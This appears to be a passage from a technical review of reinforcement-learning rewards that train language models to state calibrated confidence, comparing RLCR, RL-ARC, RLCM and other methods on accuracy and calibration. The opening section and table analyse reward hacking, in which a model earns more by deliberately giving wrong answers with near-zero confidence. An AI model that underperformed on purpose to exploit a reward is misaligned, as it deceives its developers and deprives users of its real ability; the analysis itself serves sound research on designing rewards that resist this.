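A model can always lower its chance *p* of being right by sometimes writing nonsense, so a reward is hackable if the honest expected reward is higher at a lower *p*. Under the combined rewards in the table below, a deliberately wrong answer with near-zero confidence earns about 0, so it is the better choice whenever honest effort has a negative expected reward. Brier-2 doubles the Brier term, and Log-1 is the logarithmic reward described above.

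| Reward | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Honest expected reward | Deliberate error pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (RLVR) | 1 | 0 | *p* | never |
| Brier score only | −(1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | −*p*(1 − *p*) | whenever *p* is below 1 |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 1 − (1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | *p*² | never |
| Brier-2 | 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² | −2*c*² | 2*p*² − *p* | when *p* is below 0.5 |
| Log-1 | 1 + ln *c* | ln(1 − *c*) | *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) | when *p* is below about 0.648 |
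| Brier-log Hybrid | *c* | *c* + ln(1 − *c*) | *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) | never |

For Brier-2, setting 2*p*² − *p* to zero gives a break-even point of *p* = 1/2. The equation for Log-1 has no such simple solution, but its break-even point is *p* = 0.648, where the two logarithmic terms add up to −0.648 and cancel the reward for correctness.

A model trained with Brier-2 will not necessarily learn to give useless answers with near-zero confidence. An answer with a 40% chance of being correct and honestly stated confidence gets an average reward of −0.08. Raising that chance to 45% increases the average to −0.045, so small improvements in accuracy are still rewarded. But if the model happens to write a useless answer with near-zero confidence, it gets a reward of about 0, which is above the average for that question, so training makes such answers more common.

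Developers can repair some hackable rewards. Tan and colleagues reduce the weight of the logarithmic term to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which satisfies the condition for all confidences above 1/203. Limiting confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 then removes the incentive to fail deliberately. They also show that rounding does little harm, because a model that can state only whole percentages still does best by stating one of the two values on either side of its true chance of being correct.

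### What the proofs assume

The probability *p* in these proofs describes the model's uncertainty. A written answer is either right or wrong, and as Damani and colleagues note, *p* only makes sense for a model with limited information or computation. The proofs compare the answers such a model could give, but do not show how quickly it will learn to give better ones. They also rely on the grader, because the reward favors confidence that matches the grader's verdicts even if it wrongly rejects some right answers. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work.

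The proofs also assume that training reaches the optimum. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give a reason to doubt this for the confidence part of the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the three models they examined stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model actually samples, and Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient for each value is proportional to how often the model states it. (A gradient is the direction and strength of the change that training makes.)

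For example, suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on a question, but states 90% confidence in 99 of 100 responses and 30% in the other. By their formula, the push towards saying 30% is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model stated each confidence half the time. They also prove that a model which never states a confidence within *δ* of the true chance has an expected Brier score at least *δ*² above the minimum. A model that never goes below 80% on this question would have an expected Brier score at least 0.25 above the minimum.

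When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the MinervaMath benchmark than on the easier Math500, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. So the model became less overconfident overall without learning to recognize hard questions. This shows that training can stop well short of optimal calibration, but not that it reduces accuracy.

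Theorem 1 also treats each question separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 10% chance on a hard one, and only has the capacity to raise the first to 90% or the second to 25%. The 1/0 reward favors improving the hard question, because the gain is 15 points rather than 10, and average accuracy rises to 52.5%. Under RLCR, the expected reward increases by 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17 for improving the easy question and only 0.0625 − 0.01 = 0.0525 for the hard one. RLCR therefore favors the easy question, and average accuracy rises only to 50%.

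In this example, RLCR lowers accuracy by 2.5 points compared with the 1/0 reward, even though training has worked perfectly and the model has no incentive to answer badly. Tan and colleagues allow for this possibility, suggesting that developers may need to trade calibration against accuracy if a model's capacity is limited or training is difficult. Only experiments can show how often real models face such a choice.

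### How little a hard question earns

RLCR favors the easy question because *p*² is almost flat near zero. The following figures are original calculations from the papers' formulas, not published results. The slope of *p*² is 2*p*, while the honest reward under RLVR has a slope of 1. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 11% earns 0.0021 under RLCR, about a fifth of the 0.01 it earns under RLVR. The two slopes are equal at 50%. At 90%, a small improvement earns 1.8 times as much under RLCR as under RLVR.

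This is partly because every reward that meets Tan and colleagues' condition is, apart from constants, a weighted sum of abstention rewards over all thresholds. The weight on threshold *t* is *f*′(*t*), which for RLCR is 2(1 − *t*). A model with a 10% chance of being right would decline to answer at every threshold above 10%, and those thresholds carry 81% of the weight. It would still decline at nearly all of them if its answer were slightly better, so the improvement would add no reward there.

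Two rewards can both be free of hacking and still give a model very different incentives to work on hard questions. If developers halve the Brier term, the honest reward becomes (*p* + *p*²)/2. An improvement at 10% then raises the reward 0.6 times as much as under RLVR and three times as much as under RLCR. Honest confidence is still best, but the penalty for misstating it is halved. The Brier-log Hybrid also meets Tan and colleagues' condition, but its slope at 10% is about 0.105, roughly half of RLCR's.

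The slope of 2*p* assumes that the model's stated confidence equals *p*, its chance of being right. If it states confidence *c* instead, a right answer earns 2*c* more than a wrong one. For example, if an overconfident model says 90% on a question it has a 10% chance of getting right, the difference is 1.8 points, compared with 1 point under RLVR. RLCR therefore weakens the incentive to answer hard questions correctly only after the model has learned to state low confidence on them. The Qwen3-8B model that Wang and colleagues trained had not fully learned this, so RLCR probably weakened its incentive less than 2*p* suggests.

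GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also offset the slope. If every response to a question states the same confidence, RLCR multiplies both the gap between right and wrong answers and the standard deviation by 2*c*, so the factors cancel. In the earlier group of eight answers with one right, if all eight state 12.5% confidence, the right answer receives 0.234 and each wrong one −0.016. After normalization, the scores are +2.65 and −0.38, the same as under the 1/0 reward.

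The factors no longer cancel when confidence varies within the group. If one of the seven wrong answers states 90% confidence instead, its reward is −0.81, which increases the standard deviation. The right answer's score falls to +1.11, and the overconfident answer's score is −2.54. The six cautious wrong answers each score +0.24, so training makes them slightly more likely. The right answer still scores highest, but much of the update goes into correcting one answer's overstated confidence.

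If the shallow slope were the main reason for reported losses of accuracy, the losses should be worst in experiments without this normalization. The published results do not fit that pattern. Damani and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation because they thought this might help with extremely miscalibrated examples, yet they report almost no loss. Ma and colleagues describe GRPO with the division and report a clear loss. Their models and training data also differ, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of the slope, but the slope alone is a poor explanation for their conflicting results.

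### The argument from conflicting gradients

Ma and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy with their Proposition 4.2, which concerns the inner product of the gradient that increases accuracy and the gradient that reduces calibration error. A small step that improves calibration also raises accuracy if this inner product is positive, and lowers it if the inner product is negative. The inner product uses the Fisher metric, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities of the model's responses.

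The proposition depends on the following premises:

- The model's confidence on a question is the mean of the confidences attached to its possible responses, weighted by how likely it is to give each one.
- The calibration loss compares this mean confidence with the model's mean accuracy on the question.
- The model is overconfident, so its mean confidence is higher than its accuracy.
- Confidence and correctness are positively correlated, so right responses have higher confidence on average than wrong ones.

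These premises are plausible for many models after RLVR, though the correlation can be close to zero. The derivation also requires that the model can adjust the probability of each response freely, which is only approximately true of a real network. Under these conditions, Ma and colleagues find that the inner product equals a negative number times the covariance between correctness and confidence. Intuitively, training can lower mean confidence by making high-confidence responses rarer, and accuracy falls because those responses are right more often than the others.

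This conclusion depends on a step in the paper's appendix. The calibration loss contains both the model's confidence and its accuracy, and both change as the model changes. But when Ma and colleagues take the gradient of the loss, they keep only the part that comes from confidence. They justify this by citing an "Assumption 3", although the proposition lists only two assumptions. In effect, the proof holds accuracy fixed, so the only way to close the gap between confidence and accuracy is to reduce confidence.

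Restoring the missing part reverses the result for squared loss. Let *c* now be the mean confidence, *p* the accuracy, and *Δ* the mean confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. The loss is (*c* − *p*)², and the gradient that reduces it is −2(*c* − *p*) times the gradient of *c* minus the gradient of *p*. The inner product of the accuracy gradient with the gradient of *c* is the covariance, *p*(1 − *p*)*Δ*. Its inner product with itself is the variance of correctness, *p*(1 − *p*). Combining these gives

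inner product = 2(*c* − *p*) × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 − *Δ*)

*Δ* is at most 1, so this is never negative for an overconfident model. Suppose a model gets 40% of its responses right, with a mean confidence of 96% on right responses and 86% on wrong ones. Its overall mean confidence is 90% and *Δ* is 0.1. The inner product is −0.024 if accuracy is held fixed and +0.216 if accuracy can change. An overconfident model can close the gap by becoming less confident or more accurate, and the full gradient includes both effects.

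The proposition establishes something narrower than the paper claims. It applies to training that computes a target from the model's current accuracy, treats that target as a constant, and uses the resulting confidence signal to update the whole response. Such training can make good answers rarer because they carry high confidence. Ma and colleagues' method also computes a target partly from the accuracy of a group of responses, but it avoids this problem by applying the confidence reward only to the words that state the confidence.

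The proposition does not cover RLCR, because RLCR's Brier term compares each response's confidence with whether that same response was right. For this term, we can again assume that the model can freely adjust the probability of each response. The inner product with the accuracy gradient is then *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the mean of *c*² over wrong responses and the mean of (1 − *c*)² over right ones, where *c* is the confidence of a single response. If all the right responses in the example have 96% confidence and all the wrong ones 86%, this gives 0.24 × (0.740 − 0.002), or about +0.18. RLCR's Brier term therefore raises this overconfident model's accuracy, because it penalizes confident errors most.

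Under RLCR, the Brier term conflicts with the correctness term on hard questions where the model is already calibrated. If a model has a 10% chance of being right and always says 10%, the inner product for the Brier term is 0.09 × (0.01 − 0.81) = −0.072. The correctness term contributes +0.09, which leaves +0.018, a fifth of what RLVR would give. This is the same effect as the shallow slope of *p*² at low *p*. The total can never be negative under RLCR, because every right answer earns at least as much as every wrong one.

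### A slower route to the same optimum

The combined reward can be highest at the most accurate answer even where two gradients conflict. The gradients' inner product measures the effect of one small step from the model's current position, whereas Theorem 1 describes where the combined reward is highest. On the calibrated 10% question, the Brier term cancels four-fifths of the push towards accuracy, but the remaining fifth points towards better answers, so enough training would reach the most accurate one.

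A simple example shows how much the delay could matter. Suppose training can adjust only one number, the log-odds of answering a single question correctly. The model starts with a 10% chance of being right and always states its true chance. Both rewards use the same kind of small gradient step, without normalization. By the time RLVR has raised the chance to 50%, RLCR has raised it only to about 13%. RLCR needs 2.7 times as many steps as RLVR to reach 50%, but it is faster from there on and reaches 90% after 1.7 times as many steps in total. Both rewards eventually bring the chance arbitrarily close to 100%.

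This example exaggerates the delay for most real training runs. With GRPO's normalization, training would follow the same path under both rewards, because all the responses in the example state the same confidence. A model that started out overconfident would also get a stronger push towards correct answers under RLCR until its confidence fell. Still, a comparison after a fixed number of steps can find a large loss of accuracy even when both rewards have the same optimum. Ma and colleagues compare their models after 120 steps unless they state otherwise, so their results cannot by themselves distinguish slower learning from a lower limit on accuracy. It would help to continue both kinds of training until accuracy stopped rising. If the gap closed, RLCR would only have been slower; otherwise, the likelier causes would be limited capacity or training that settles short of the optimum.

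## Developers' own tests reporting little or no accuracy loss

Developers of calibration-aware methods usually compare a model trained with their method to one trained with the plain 1/0 reward. If both models start from the same weights and train on the same questions, the reward should account for most of any difference in accuracy. On questions like those in the training data, developers usually report an average loss of less than one point. Changes on single benchmarks are sometimes larger than the average, and few of the tests could have reliably detected a loss of one or two points.

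### RLCR against ordinary RLVR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, with GRPO on one of two datasets. The first, HotPotQA-Modified, has 20,000 questions with eight paragraphs each. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the remaining text often didn't contain enough information to be sure of the answer. The second has 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers.

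Of the seven methods compared, only the base model, RLVR and RLCR generate their own answers. The other four reuse the RLVR model's answers and compute a new confidence for each, so they cannot lose accuracy relative to RLVR. Two of them use a second language model trained as a classifier, one applies a small probe to the RLVR model's internal activations, and one averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

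| Trained on | Tested on | Base accuracy | RLVR accuracy | RLCR accuracy | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | three math datasets | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Big-Math | five other datasets | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

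RLCR is less accurate than RLVR in three of the four comparisons and more accurate in the fourth. In the training domains, the losses are much smaller than the gains from training, which were about 22 points on HotpotQA and 17 on math. The HotpotQA test has 1,000 questions, so a 0.9-point gap is nine questions.

The differences on other datasets are larger. Given the sizes of the test sets, the standard error of the difference between the two models' averages is at most about one point. The 2.3-point gain after HotpotQA training is therefore probably a real difference between those two trained models, while the 1.6-point loss after math training could be chance. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs.

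The classifiers are a useful comparison because they cannot reduce accuracy. On math, both matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR did better on unfamiliar tasks, where its AUROC after HotpotQA training was 0.68, against 0.58 and 0.60 for the classifiers. RLCR also needs only one model, whereas a classifier requires running a second 7B model on every answer.

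### Separating the reward from the longer output

RLCR's prompt calls for reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and then a confidence. The RLVR model was trained with a shorter prompt that calls for only reasoning and an answer. The models compared above therefore differ in prompt and output length as well as reward. To separate these effects, Damani and colleagues tested both HotpotQA-trained models with and without the analysis.

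| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | Tokens per response | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 53.9% |
| RLVR with analysis | 62.3% | 224 | 0.34 | 52.6% |
| RLCR without analysis | 61.7% | 113 | 0.09 | 56.5% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 249 | 0.03 | 56.2% |

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from training with the reward. Asking the RLVR model for an analysis lowers its ECE by only 0.03, and the RLCR model has an ECE of just 0.09 even when it skips the analysis.

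On HotpotQA, RLCR is 0.2 points less accurate than the other model when the prompt has both write an analysis, and 1.3 points less accurate when neither does. On the other datasets, RLCR is more accurate with or without the analysis, so the longer output does not explain its advantage there. The analysis is also unlikely to have helped directly, because the model writes it after giving its answer.

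This experiment removes the analysis only at test time, from a model that wrote one in every training response. It can't show how the reward would affect accuracy if the model had never practised writing analyses. Testing that would require training with RLCR on the short format, or training an RLVR model on the long one.

### The supervised warm-up

On math problems, the RLCR model's analyses were generic and seldom referred to particular steps of the solution. To improve them, Damani and colleagues tried a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. They had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, analyze the base model's solutions to 500 problems, then trained the base model on the solutions and analyses together.

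The resulting model had the best calibration of any they trained on math, with an ECE of 0.08 on math and 0.18 elsewhere. Testing it only on math would have missed nearly all of the accuracy loss. Its math accuracy was 72.2%, only half a point below ordinary RLCR, but its accuracy on the five other datasets was 43.8%, which is 7.1 points below ordinary RLCR and 4 points below the base model.

Damani and colleagues suggest that the warm-up may have caused catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. But the model had written the solutions in the warm-up texts itself, so only the analyses were new to it, and it is unclear why 500 of them would do so much harm. An RLVR model with the same warm-up would have helped to show whether the calibration reward contributed.

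### RL-ARC and what its averages hide

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also uses verbalized confidence, but the model outputs separate confidence scores for its reasoning and its answer. The reward is RLCR's with an added penalty. This penalty grows with the gap between the two scores when the answer is right, and with the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Lee and Lee trained three models on Big-Math with GRPO.

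| Model | Tested on | Base accuracy | RLVR accuracy | RL-ARC accuracy | RLVR ECE | RL-ARC ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | math | 41.2% | 56.9% | 56.5% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | other tasks | 43.5% | 47.6% | 47.3% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | math | 55.6% | 66.6% | 66.1% | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | other tasks | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.6% | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B | math | 33.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
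| Llama-8B | other tasks | 46.0% | 40.5% | 43.3% | 0.53 | 0.19 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy is nearly the same with RLVR and RL-ARC, but results on some individual benchmarks differ widely. Accuracy on MATH-500 is 64% with RLVR and 58% with RL-ARC. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it is 48% with RLVR and 38% with RL-ARC, only one point above the base model's 37%. Small gains on other benchmarks offset these losses in the averages. For Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC is more accurate than RLVR on both MATH-500 and GPQA.

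The math average gives every benchmark the same weight, although GSM8K has 1,319 problems and AIME24, a set of competition problems, has only 30. One extra AIME24 problem counts as much as about 17 problems from MATH-500. Qwen2.5-7B solved four AIME24 problems with RL-ARC and three with RLVR, and the extra problem offset more than half of the MATH-500 loss in the average.

The same weighting can exaggerate a loss. Llama-8B's 2.8-point drop on math is the largest in the table, but it comes mainly from solving three fewer problems on AIME24 and two fewer out of 40 on AMC23, another competition set. On Big-Math, which has 1,000 test problems, RL-ARC scored two points higher than RLVR. Both the drop and the near-tie for Qwen2.5-7B are therefore weak evidence about whether RL-ARC reduces accuracy.

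RL-ARC's largest advantage over RLVR is 4.4 points, for Qwen3-8B on tasks outside the training domain, and most of it comes from RLVR lowering the model's accuracy. On NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, accuracy fell from 49% to 33% after RLVR training but was 50% after RL-ARC. Averaged over the six tasks, RL-ARC is level with the base model. For Llama-8B, RL-ARC also beats RLVR outside the training domain but does worse than the base model. A method can therefore beat RLVR on these tasks without improving the model's accuracy on them.

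### RLCM and the form of the reward

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes RLCM (Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin). RLCM measures confidence with a probe, a small network that estimates the model's chance of reaching the right answer from its internal state, rather than with verbalized confidence or token probabilities. During training, the developers cut off each chain of reasoning at several points and make the model answer immediately a few times at each point, to estimate its chance of success from there. The reward is 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus a tenth of the confidence margin. This margin is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half of the immediate answers were right, minus its average confidence at the other points.

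The margin is always between −1 and 1, so a right answer scores at least 0.9 and a wrong one at most −0.9. The confidence term is therefore too small to make any wrong answer score higher than a right one.

The developers trained a 7B Qwen model, already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on math problems. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 62.1% with GRPO and 61.8% with RLCM, and ECE was lower with RLCM (0.091 versus 0.130). Accuracy changes on individual benchmarks ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.3. On code, logic and science questions, RLCM scored higher by 0.9, 0.7 and 1.1 points. The GRPO model has no probe, so the developers trained one for it afterwards, and the ECE comparison depends partly on how well they trained it.

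They also report less favorable results for other rewards. When they varied the weight of a Brier reward, better calibration came with lower accuracy. In a second experiment, they kept the probe and the weight of 0.1 but changed the confidence term. With a Brier penalty on the final answer alone, accuracy on three hard math benchmarks was about the same as with GRPO, but the model remained badly overconfident, with an ECE between 0.20 and 0.32.

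Accuracy fell further with a bonus for confidence in right final answers, to 4.0, 2.3 and 4.5 points below GRPO on the same three benchmarks. Under this reward, a right answer earns between 1 and 1.1 and a wrong one always earns −1, so a wrong answer never earns more than a right one. The loss must have come from how training proceeded or from chance.

Better confidence estimates can also raise accuracy when a system combines several answers to one question. With responses limited to 8,000 tokens, single attempts were correct 62.7% of the time for the RLCM model and 62.9% for the GRPO model. Choosing the most common answer from many attempts raised accuracy to 73.3% for RLCM and 71.9% for GRPO. Weighting each vote by its confidence added another 1.5 points for RLCM, reaching 74.8%, and 0.4 points for GRPO, reaching 72.3%. Users who sample many answers per question might therefore gain accuracy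 from calibration training even if single answers are no better.

### When the confidence is the answer's own probability

A verbalized confidence is separate text, so in principle a model can change "90%" to "60%" without changing its answer. When the confidence is the probability of the answer itself, training on token probabilities also changes the distribution from which the answer comes. If a model must label a message "Safe" or "Unsafe" and gives "Safe" a probability of 0.9, training can lower that to 0.6 without changing the label. But if training lowers it to 0.4, "Unsafe" has a probability of 0.6 and becomes the model's answer.

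Measured accuracy also depends on how the answer is chosen. Suppose a calibrated model choosing between two labels gives its preferred one a probability of 0.7. If it always picks that label, it is right 70% of the time. If it samples a label according to the probabilities, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. An overconfident model that prefers the same labels but gives them probabilities near 1 would be right about 70% of the time under either rule.

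Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied this kind of confidence, partly at Amazon Web Services, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026). Their models reason and then write one decision token, such as "Safe" or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Before training, the models gave the decision token a probability above 0.99 in 94% to 100% of sampled responses. When the researchers swapped in reasoning from another question that supported a different label, the decision changed in at least 92% of cases, so the last token mostly copies a conclusion the model has already reached.

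Yaldiz and colleagues apply GRPO to every token except the decision token, which they train separately. Its target is a probability of 1 for the chosen label if the answer was right, and an equal probability for every label if it was wrong. Moving evenly towards the equal target doesn't change the answer, because it shrinks the leading label's advantage without reversing it. Yaldiz and colleagues say that the chosen label stays on top as long as its probability is above one divided by the number of options. That is true for two options but not for more, since with three, a label at 0.35 can rank below one at 0.60.

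The developers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of either commonsense questions or content moderation, and tested each model on the dataset its examples came from and on one other dataset. In the 12 comparisons with GRPO, the change in accuracy ranged from −2.7 to +2.5 points and averaged +0.3. The two largest losses, 2.7 and 1.4 points, were both on CommonsenseQA, one of the two training datasets. ECE fell in all 12 comparisons, by 3 to 8.4 points on a 100-point scale.

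The correction is only partial, even in theory. If a response has probability *p* of being right and there are *K* options, the average target for the chosen label is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*K*. With two options and *p* = 0.7, the average target is 0.85. A moderation model that is right 88% of the time would be overconfident by about 6 points on average, and the reported ECE on the OpenAI Moderation dataset was 7.1 to 8.7. These results therefore provide little evidence about how much accuracy a model would lose if it were fully calibrated.

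Yaldiz and colleagues adjusted the confidences of the plain GRPO models after training, using isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from confidence to observed accuracy. On the two moderation datasets, this gave a lower ECE than their own method alone in five of six cases. Adding isotonic regression to their method usually lowered ECE further.

### Training on confidence alone

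*Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) provides less direct evidence. According to Damani and colleagues, it trains models with a clipped logarithmic score, has no separate reward for correctness, and covers only tasks without extended reasoning. They warn that models trained this way can lose accuracy by hacking the confidence reward, but cite no accuracy figures for the method.

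The danger depends on which part of the response the reward acts on, and their description does not specify this. If the reward acts on the whole response, a model can exploit it in the same way as the Brier score alone. If it acts only on the confidence stated after a fixed answer, it gives no incentive to answer badly, and accuracy can change only because the same parameters produce both the answer and the confidence. RLVR is not the natural baseline in either case, since the method is not meant to teach the model to solve more problems. Unchanged accuracy would not show that a model can learn to answer better and to state its confidence honestly at the same time.

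### How large a loss the tests could miss

The developers' summaries are often more favorable than their figures support. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Damani and colleagues claim "no loss in accuracy" both in and out of the training domain. In another version, they write "maintaining strong accuracy", which better fits the 1.6-point drop after math training. Lee and Lee write that RL-ARC works without "substantially" sacrificing performance, and Yaldiz and colleagues call differences of up to 2.7 points marginal. None of them states in advance how large a loss would count as real, and their main accuracy tables have no error bars.

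Damani and colleagues do not report how often RLVR and RLCR differ in correctness on the 1,000 HotpotQA questions. If they differ on 15%, a plausible figure, the 95% confidence interval for RLCR's change in accuracy would run from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.5. The result would then be compatible with no loss, but also with a loss that many developers would care about. Narrowing the interval to one point on either side would take about 5,800 questions.

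More test questions would not remove the variation between training runs. Lee and Lee tried six settings of RL-ARC's two penalty weights on Qwen2.5-7B, and average math accuracy ranged from 54.1% to 57.6% with no clear pattern. The RLVR model's 56.9% lies inside that range. The differences could come from the weights, in which case keeping accuracy depends on tuning them well, or from chance, in which case a gap of 0.3 points between two single runs is very weak evidence of a real difference. Repeating each setting with several random seeds would show which explanation is right.

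Yaldiz and colleagues saved several checkpoints of their baseline models during training and reported the one that scored best on the test set. This overstates accuracy, especially for methods whose scores vary more between checkpoints.

Developers also choose which competing methods to run and how carefully to tune them. In both the RLCM and RL-ARC papers, RLCR was less accurate than plain reinforcement learning on the math averages, a result that also makes the papers' own methods look better. These two papers and the one by Damani and colleagues all rule out a collapse like the one Tan and colleagues saw with the Brier score alone, but their tests could all miss a consistent loss of one or two points.

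## Repeat tests that find a loss, and methods that train answers and confidence separately

Researchers who compare RLCR with their own method often find that RLCR lowers accuracy by several points. They are independent of RLCR's developers, but they have a stake in the result because their own method looks better when RLCR does badly. Some of the reported losses are too large to be due to chance, but the loss that Ma and colleagues emphasize, on a set of 30 competition problems, could easily be due to chance.

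### RLCR and CCGSPG on Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, which skips the usual long reasoning phase. They used GRPO with groups of eight answers on DeepScaleR, a math problem set, and tested each model after 120 steps. They ran both RLCR and CCGSPG (Confidence-calibrated Group Sequence Policy Gradient). CCGSPG, a method by Liu, Wang and Xu, changes the training objective according to the probability of the whole response.

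Plain GRPO and CCGSPG trained on the ordinary prompts, while RLCR's prompt added an instruction to write a confidence between 0 and 1 after the answer. Ma and colleagues tested the GRPO model with and without that instruction, so it has two sets of accuracy figures.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | AMC24 | Average | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no stated confidence | 90.4% | 42.5% | 29.2% | 76.1% | 63.9% | 60.4% | 0.248 |
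| GRPO, stated confidence | 88.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% | 72.0% | 58.9% | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 90.2% | 32.8% | 24.1% | 75.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| CCGSPG | 88.6% | 38.3% | 27.5% | 71.1% | 62.3% | 57.6% | 0.230 |

The paper's main example of a loss is on AIME24, where accuracy falls from 40.0% with GRPO to 32.8% with RLCR. Accuracy also falls from 32.0% to 26.7% on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems.

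The average loss on math depends on the baseline. RLCR is 3.9 points behind GRPO without a stated confidence, but only 0.9 points behind GRPO with one. Against GRPO with a stated confidence, RLCR is ahead on MATH-500, AMC23 and AMC24 and behind only on the two AIME sets, which have just 30 problems each but make up 40% of the average. If every problem counted equally, RLCR would be about 1.5 points ahead of GRPO with a stated confidence and about 1.1 points behind GRPO without one, assuming each AMC set has about 40 problems.

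Neither baseline isolates the effect of the reward. Asking the original Qwen3-8B for a confidence lowers its accuracy from 49.0% to 46.4% before any training. The RLCR model was trained with this request, whereas the GRPO model first received it at test time. A fair baseline would train with the confidence prompt and the plain 1/0 reward. For somebody deciding whether to replace an existing GRPO model, though, 3.9 points is the relevant figure, because that model does not have to state a confidence.

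CCGSPG doesn't ask for a stated confidence, so its natural baseline is GRPO without one. Its accuracy is lower than that baseline's on all five sets, by 2.8 points on average. It barely improves ECE, from 0.248 to 0.230, but raises AUROC from 0.749 to 0.815.

### How much of the AIME24 gap could be chance

A gap of 7.2 points on 30 problems is about two problems. Ma and colleagues state in their appendix that they sampled four answers per problem on small test sets, which makes 120 answers per model. (Their main text mentions eight samples for one AIME24 experiment, and 32.8% is not a possible score with either number.)

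If the 120 answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two models would be 6.2 points. But a model that solves a problem once will usually solve it again, so four answers to one problem provide less information than answers to four different problems. If a model's four answers to each problem always agreed, the standard error would be 12.4 points.

A paired comparison is more precise. It subtracts one model's score from the other's on each problem and averages the differences, which removes the variation due to some problems being harder than others. The paper doesn't give results for individual problems, so the following estimates assume that each problem is either fairly easy for a model (solved about 89% of the time) or fairly hard (about 11%), and that the true difference between the two models varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of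 20 points.

| Standard error of the difference | Four samples per problem | Eight samples per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 10.2 points | 9.8 points |
| Paired, for new problems of the same kind | 5.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Paired, for these 30 problems only | 4.1 points | 2.9 points |

With four samples per problem, the paired 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 18 points to a gain of about 4. More samples per problem would make the comparison more precise on these 30 problems, but would help little in predicting how the two models compare on other competition problems. None of these figures includes variation between training runs.

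Under the same assumptions, the average over all five math sets has a paired standard error of about two points. RLCR's 0.9-point deficit could therefore easily be due to chance, and its 3.9-point deficit is borderline significant.

The evidence for a real loss is stronger when the other models are included. The table shows average accuracies calculated from the paper's results. DCPO is Ma and colleagues' own method.

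| Model and task | GRPO | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, math | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, math | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, math | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% |

RLCR scored below GRPO on every benchmark for Qwen3-14B and Llama, and on all three code benchmarks. The Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 36.3% with GRPO and 28.8% with RLCR. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so this gap is about 2.5 standard errors even without pairing the results by problem. DCPO uses the same confidence prompt as RLCR, so the prompt cannot explain why RLCR does worse. RLCR probably did lose accuracy in these experiments, but the size of the loss is quite uncertain.

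### How to test a claim of "no loss"

In a small experiment, an ordinary significance test usually detects no difference, whether or not one exists, so a non-significant result is weak evidence of "no loss". Clinical researchers address this problem with a non-inferiority test, in which they must show that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin.

For calibration training, researchers would choose the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results. One point might be reasonable for RLCR on HotpotQA, where ordinary RLVR gained about 23 points over the base model, since a model that lost one point would keep about 96% of that gain. The researchers would then compute a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. If the whole interval lay above −1 point, they could claim that any loss was smaller than one point. If it lay entirely below zero, they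 would have shown a loss. The AIME24 interval of −18 to +4 meets neither condition.

If the two models are equally accurate overall but differ in correctness on 15% of questions, a paired test needs about 11,800 questions to have an 80% chance of passing with a one-point margin, 2,900 with a two-point margin and 1,300 with a three-point margin.

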